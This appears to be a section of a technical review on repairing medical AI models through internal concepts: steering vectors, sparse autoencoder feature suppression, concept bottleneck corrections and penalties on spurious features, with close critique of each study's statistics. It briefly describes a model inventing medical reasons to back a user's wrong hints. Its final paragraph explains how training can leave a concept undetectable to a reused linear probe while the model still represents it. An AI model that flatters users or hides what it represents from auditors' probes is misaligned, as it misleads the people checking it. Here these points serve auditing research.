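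The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. The team trained its dictionary on 62,662 word pieces, all from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once. Changing 20 of them may have had little effect on the model's internal state. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But neither doubling the strength nor using random features changed any detections, which would also happen if the edit never reached the model. A deliberately excessive edit could have ruled out that possibility, because it should at least garble the answers if it reaches the model.

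The separator vector is the most promising of the four methods. With 19 fixes and 4 breaks, $z$ is 15/√23 ≈ 3.1, so the net gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity rises from 45% to 56%. This estimate is probably optimistic because the team computed the vector from the same hazards it used to test the repair, and strength 10 was the best of five settings. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at that strength.

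The team also scored hazard detection by searching the answers for key phrases. The search counted "call your doctor" but missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's measured baseline sensitivity from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 supposed misses were probably scoring errors. The team argues that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the same search scored the answers before and after steering. But a vector that changed only the wording of an answer would count as a fix.

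The team gives no false alarm counts for the steered models, which is the largest gap. A vector that pushed every answer towards "see a doctor" would fix missed hazards but also alarm healthy patients. In the study's real patient messages, 6% were hazardous. Among 1,000 such messages, an 11-point rise in sensitivity would catch six or seven more hazards, while each one-point fall in specificity would add about nine false alarms.

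Basu and colleagues say their results suggest "fundamental limitations" of correcting models in this way. That claim is too broad for a study of two fairly small models and one poor dictionary. The study does show that an excellent probe doesn't guarantee a useful repair. The small net gains from steering written diagnoses with the correct chapter vector also support this.

### When suppressing one feature changed the answers

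Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) got a different result with a sparser dictionary, in which about 77 features were active per word piece, compared with 1,455 in the triage study. In *PSF-Med*, they studied why medical models change their answers when someone rewords a question. They found a feature in MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about X-rays, that responded to formal phrasing. It activated strongly on "Is cardiomegaly present?" but barely on "Big heart?"

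| Repair | Answers that flipped after rewording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten in a fixed form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Suppressing random features had no effect, so this is better evidence of a specific repair than anything in the triage study. The repair made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. Rewriting the question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" produced two-thirds of the improvement in consistency with less than half the loss in accuracy, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. A developer should compare a concept repair with simple alternatives like this one.

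In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) found a similar trade-off in the larger MedGemma-27B, between resisting a user's wrong hints and retaining medical knowledge. They tried to stop the model from inventing medical reasons to support such hints. Adapting the edit to the type of prompt worked better than one fixed edit, but did not eliminate the trade-off.

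### Searching for the smallest correction

The repairs described so far apply the same rule to every case. Thapa and colleagues instead look for the few concept changes that would correct each wrong prediction, then use the corrected cases as training data. They added a concept bottleneck to an existing ovarian ultrasound model from the Mayo Clinic. The bottleneck's 34 concepts include solid components, papillary projections (small growths on the inner wall of a cyst) and ascites (fluid in the abdomen).

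For each case that the bottleneck classifies wrongly, the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every concept, and rank the concepts by its absolute size.
2. Set the top concept to 0, then to 1, and check whether either value corrects the prediction.
3. If neither does, take the top two concepts and try all four combinations of 0 and 1. Continue with eight combinations for the top three, and so on up to a chosen limit.
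4. Stop at the first combination that gives the correct class.

With a limit of five concepts, this takes at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 runs of a very small classifier, so it is fast. However, it doesn't always find the smallest possible set. Suppose the model calls a mass malignant if its logit is above 0, but gives a malignant mass a logit of −1.

| Concept | Weight | Current activation | Largest possible rise in the logit |
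|---|---|---|---|
| Papillary projections | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Solid component | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Ascites | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The search starts with papillary projections because they have the largest weight, but raising them to 1 brings the logit only to −0.7. The search then adds the solid component, which brings the logit to 0.9, and returns both concepts. Raising the solid component alone would have been enough, with a logit of 0.6. The classifier after the bottleneck is linear, so its gradients are its weights, which don't show how much room each concept has to change. Ranking by the last column would find the smallest set directly.

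Thapa and colleagues then retrained only this linear classifier, using the edited concept values with the correct diagnoses. This may not penalise reliance on spurious cues, although they say it does. Suppose a text label on the scan wrongly raises the malignancy logit, so the model calls a benign mass malignant. The search corrects the call by setting the label concept to 0, and the new training example pairs that 0 with the benign diagnosis. A concept with a value of 0 adds nothing to a linear classifier's logit, so this example can't reduce the label's weight. Training on the original case, with the label present and the benign diagnosis, would reduce it.

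Accuracy improved only slightly, from 0.740 to 0.753, on 644 ultrasound cases from outside the original data distribution, a net gain of about eight patients. If the retraining corrected eight predictions and introduced no new errors, $z$ would be 2.8, but if it corrected 50 and introduced 42 new errors, $z$ would be only 0.8, and the gain could easily be chance. The published accuracies are consistent with either possibility. The AUC stayed at 0.839, so the retraining probably changed the model's ranking of patients very little, and a slightly different decision threshold might have given the same gain.

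On 164 cases like the training data, accuracy after the repair was 0.850, still below the original model's 0.890. A second test on chest X-rays was more encouraging: overall accuracy rose from 57% to 59% and AUC from 0.82 to 0.84. The AUC for consolidation rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but for edema it fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

All these edits act on the added bottleneck, a substitute for the original classifier, so they don't show why the Mayo Clinic's own model made its mistakes. The clinic would benefit from the repair only by switching to the new classifier.

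### Suppressing concepts during training

A model may handle the suppression of concepts better if it is trained without them. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried this with two language models that use an intensive care patient's discharge note to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They wanted the models to ignore artefacts such as line breaks, section separators and the placeholders that replace patients' names.

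A language model labelled each sparse autoencoder feature three times, using the ten passages that activated it most, and no clinician checked the labels. The team suppressed a feature only if all three labels identified it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality. About half of the features with at least one such label had all three.

The team then froze the earlier layers and subtracted only the artefact features from the internal state of each word piece, so any artefacts that the dictionary had not captured remained. They trained the later layers on the edited states, so the edits were not off-distribution for the new model, as they would have been for the original.

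The data consisted of 49,832 notes, about 3.7% of which preceded a death. The table compares ordinary training with artefact suppression, using one of the three dictionary types tested. F1 penalises both missed deaths and false alarms.

| Model and layer of the edit | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | F1 at a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 → 0.858 | 0.260 → 0.296 | 0.294 → 0.300 |
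| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 → 0.843 | 0.255 → 0.284 | 0.261 → 0.270 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 → 0.874 | 0.176 → 0.279 | 0.329 → 0.341 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 → 0.852 | 0.203 → 0.304 | 0.279 → 0.309 |

Much of the rise in F1 at a threshold of 0.5 reflects where the scores fall relative to that threshold. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 11, suppression raised F1 from 0.176 to 0.279, while tuning the ordinary model's threshold raised it to 0.329. When both versions had tuned thresholds, none of the four F1 improvements was statistically significant in the team's own tests. AUC rose by a statistically significant amount in three of the four settings and fell slightly in the other, so suppression did seem to improve the ranking of patients somewhat. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the tests don't account for variation between runs.

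Mu and Chen also tried suppressing an equal number of mortality-related features. This made ClinicalBERT worse, so the benefit depended on which features were suppressed. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training brought ClinicalBERT's AUC at layer 11 to 0.855, almost as high as suppression did, but gave no benefit at layer 8.

When the team tested the models on 42,548 older notes, the best version with suppression again had a higher F1 than ordinary training in all four settings. But those notes came from the same hospital, so a shortcut based on its habits could still have worked, and a test at another hospital would be more informative. Some artefacts may carry real information, as Mu and Chen acknowledge. If doctors write longer, more heavily formatted notes for sicker patients, removing the traces of formatting could hide useful evidence.

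### Penalising reliance on a concept

Another option is to leave the concept in the representation but penalise the model for using it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* applies this to chest drains. In its training set, all 576 films with a pneumothorax showed a drain and none of the 576 films without one did, so the labels gave a classifier no reason to prefer the disease to the drain. One version of the method adds a penalty to the usual training error:

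$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,E\big[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

where $s$ is the classifier's logit and $v$ is the drain vector. For a linear classifier, this pushes the weight along the drain vector towards zero.

The team judged the repair by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across four groups of patients, those with or without pneumothorax and with or without a drain. This measure would expose a repair that helped one group by harming another, which sensitivity alone can't do. Ordinary training scored 33.3%, and training on data balanced across the four groups scored 56.0%. Penalising a drain vector learned from labelled films closed most of the gap between those scores. Some versions of the penalty used features that an AI model had picked out as spurious and reached 56% or more, but the vectors for those features were built with films from a set already balanced using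 drain labels.

The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a result of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 73%. The experiment therefore can't reliably rank the better methods. Even the balanced model was wrong nearly as often as it was right in its worst group.

Training against a concept vector can also make that vector useless for checking the repair. In the same team's experiments on bird photographs, after one method of erasing the background, a newly trained linear probe could barely detect it at the edited layer (AUC 0.59). A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. An auditor who reused the old vector might conclude that the model no longer represented the background. After any repair that involves training, the auditor should relearn the concept vector, check later layers as well as the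 edited one, and repeat the image edits on images from patients whose data the developer did not use for the repair.
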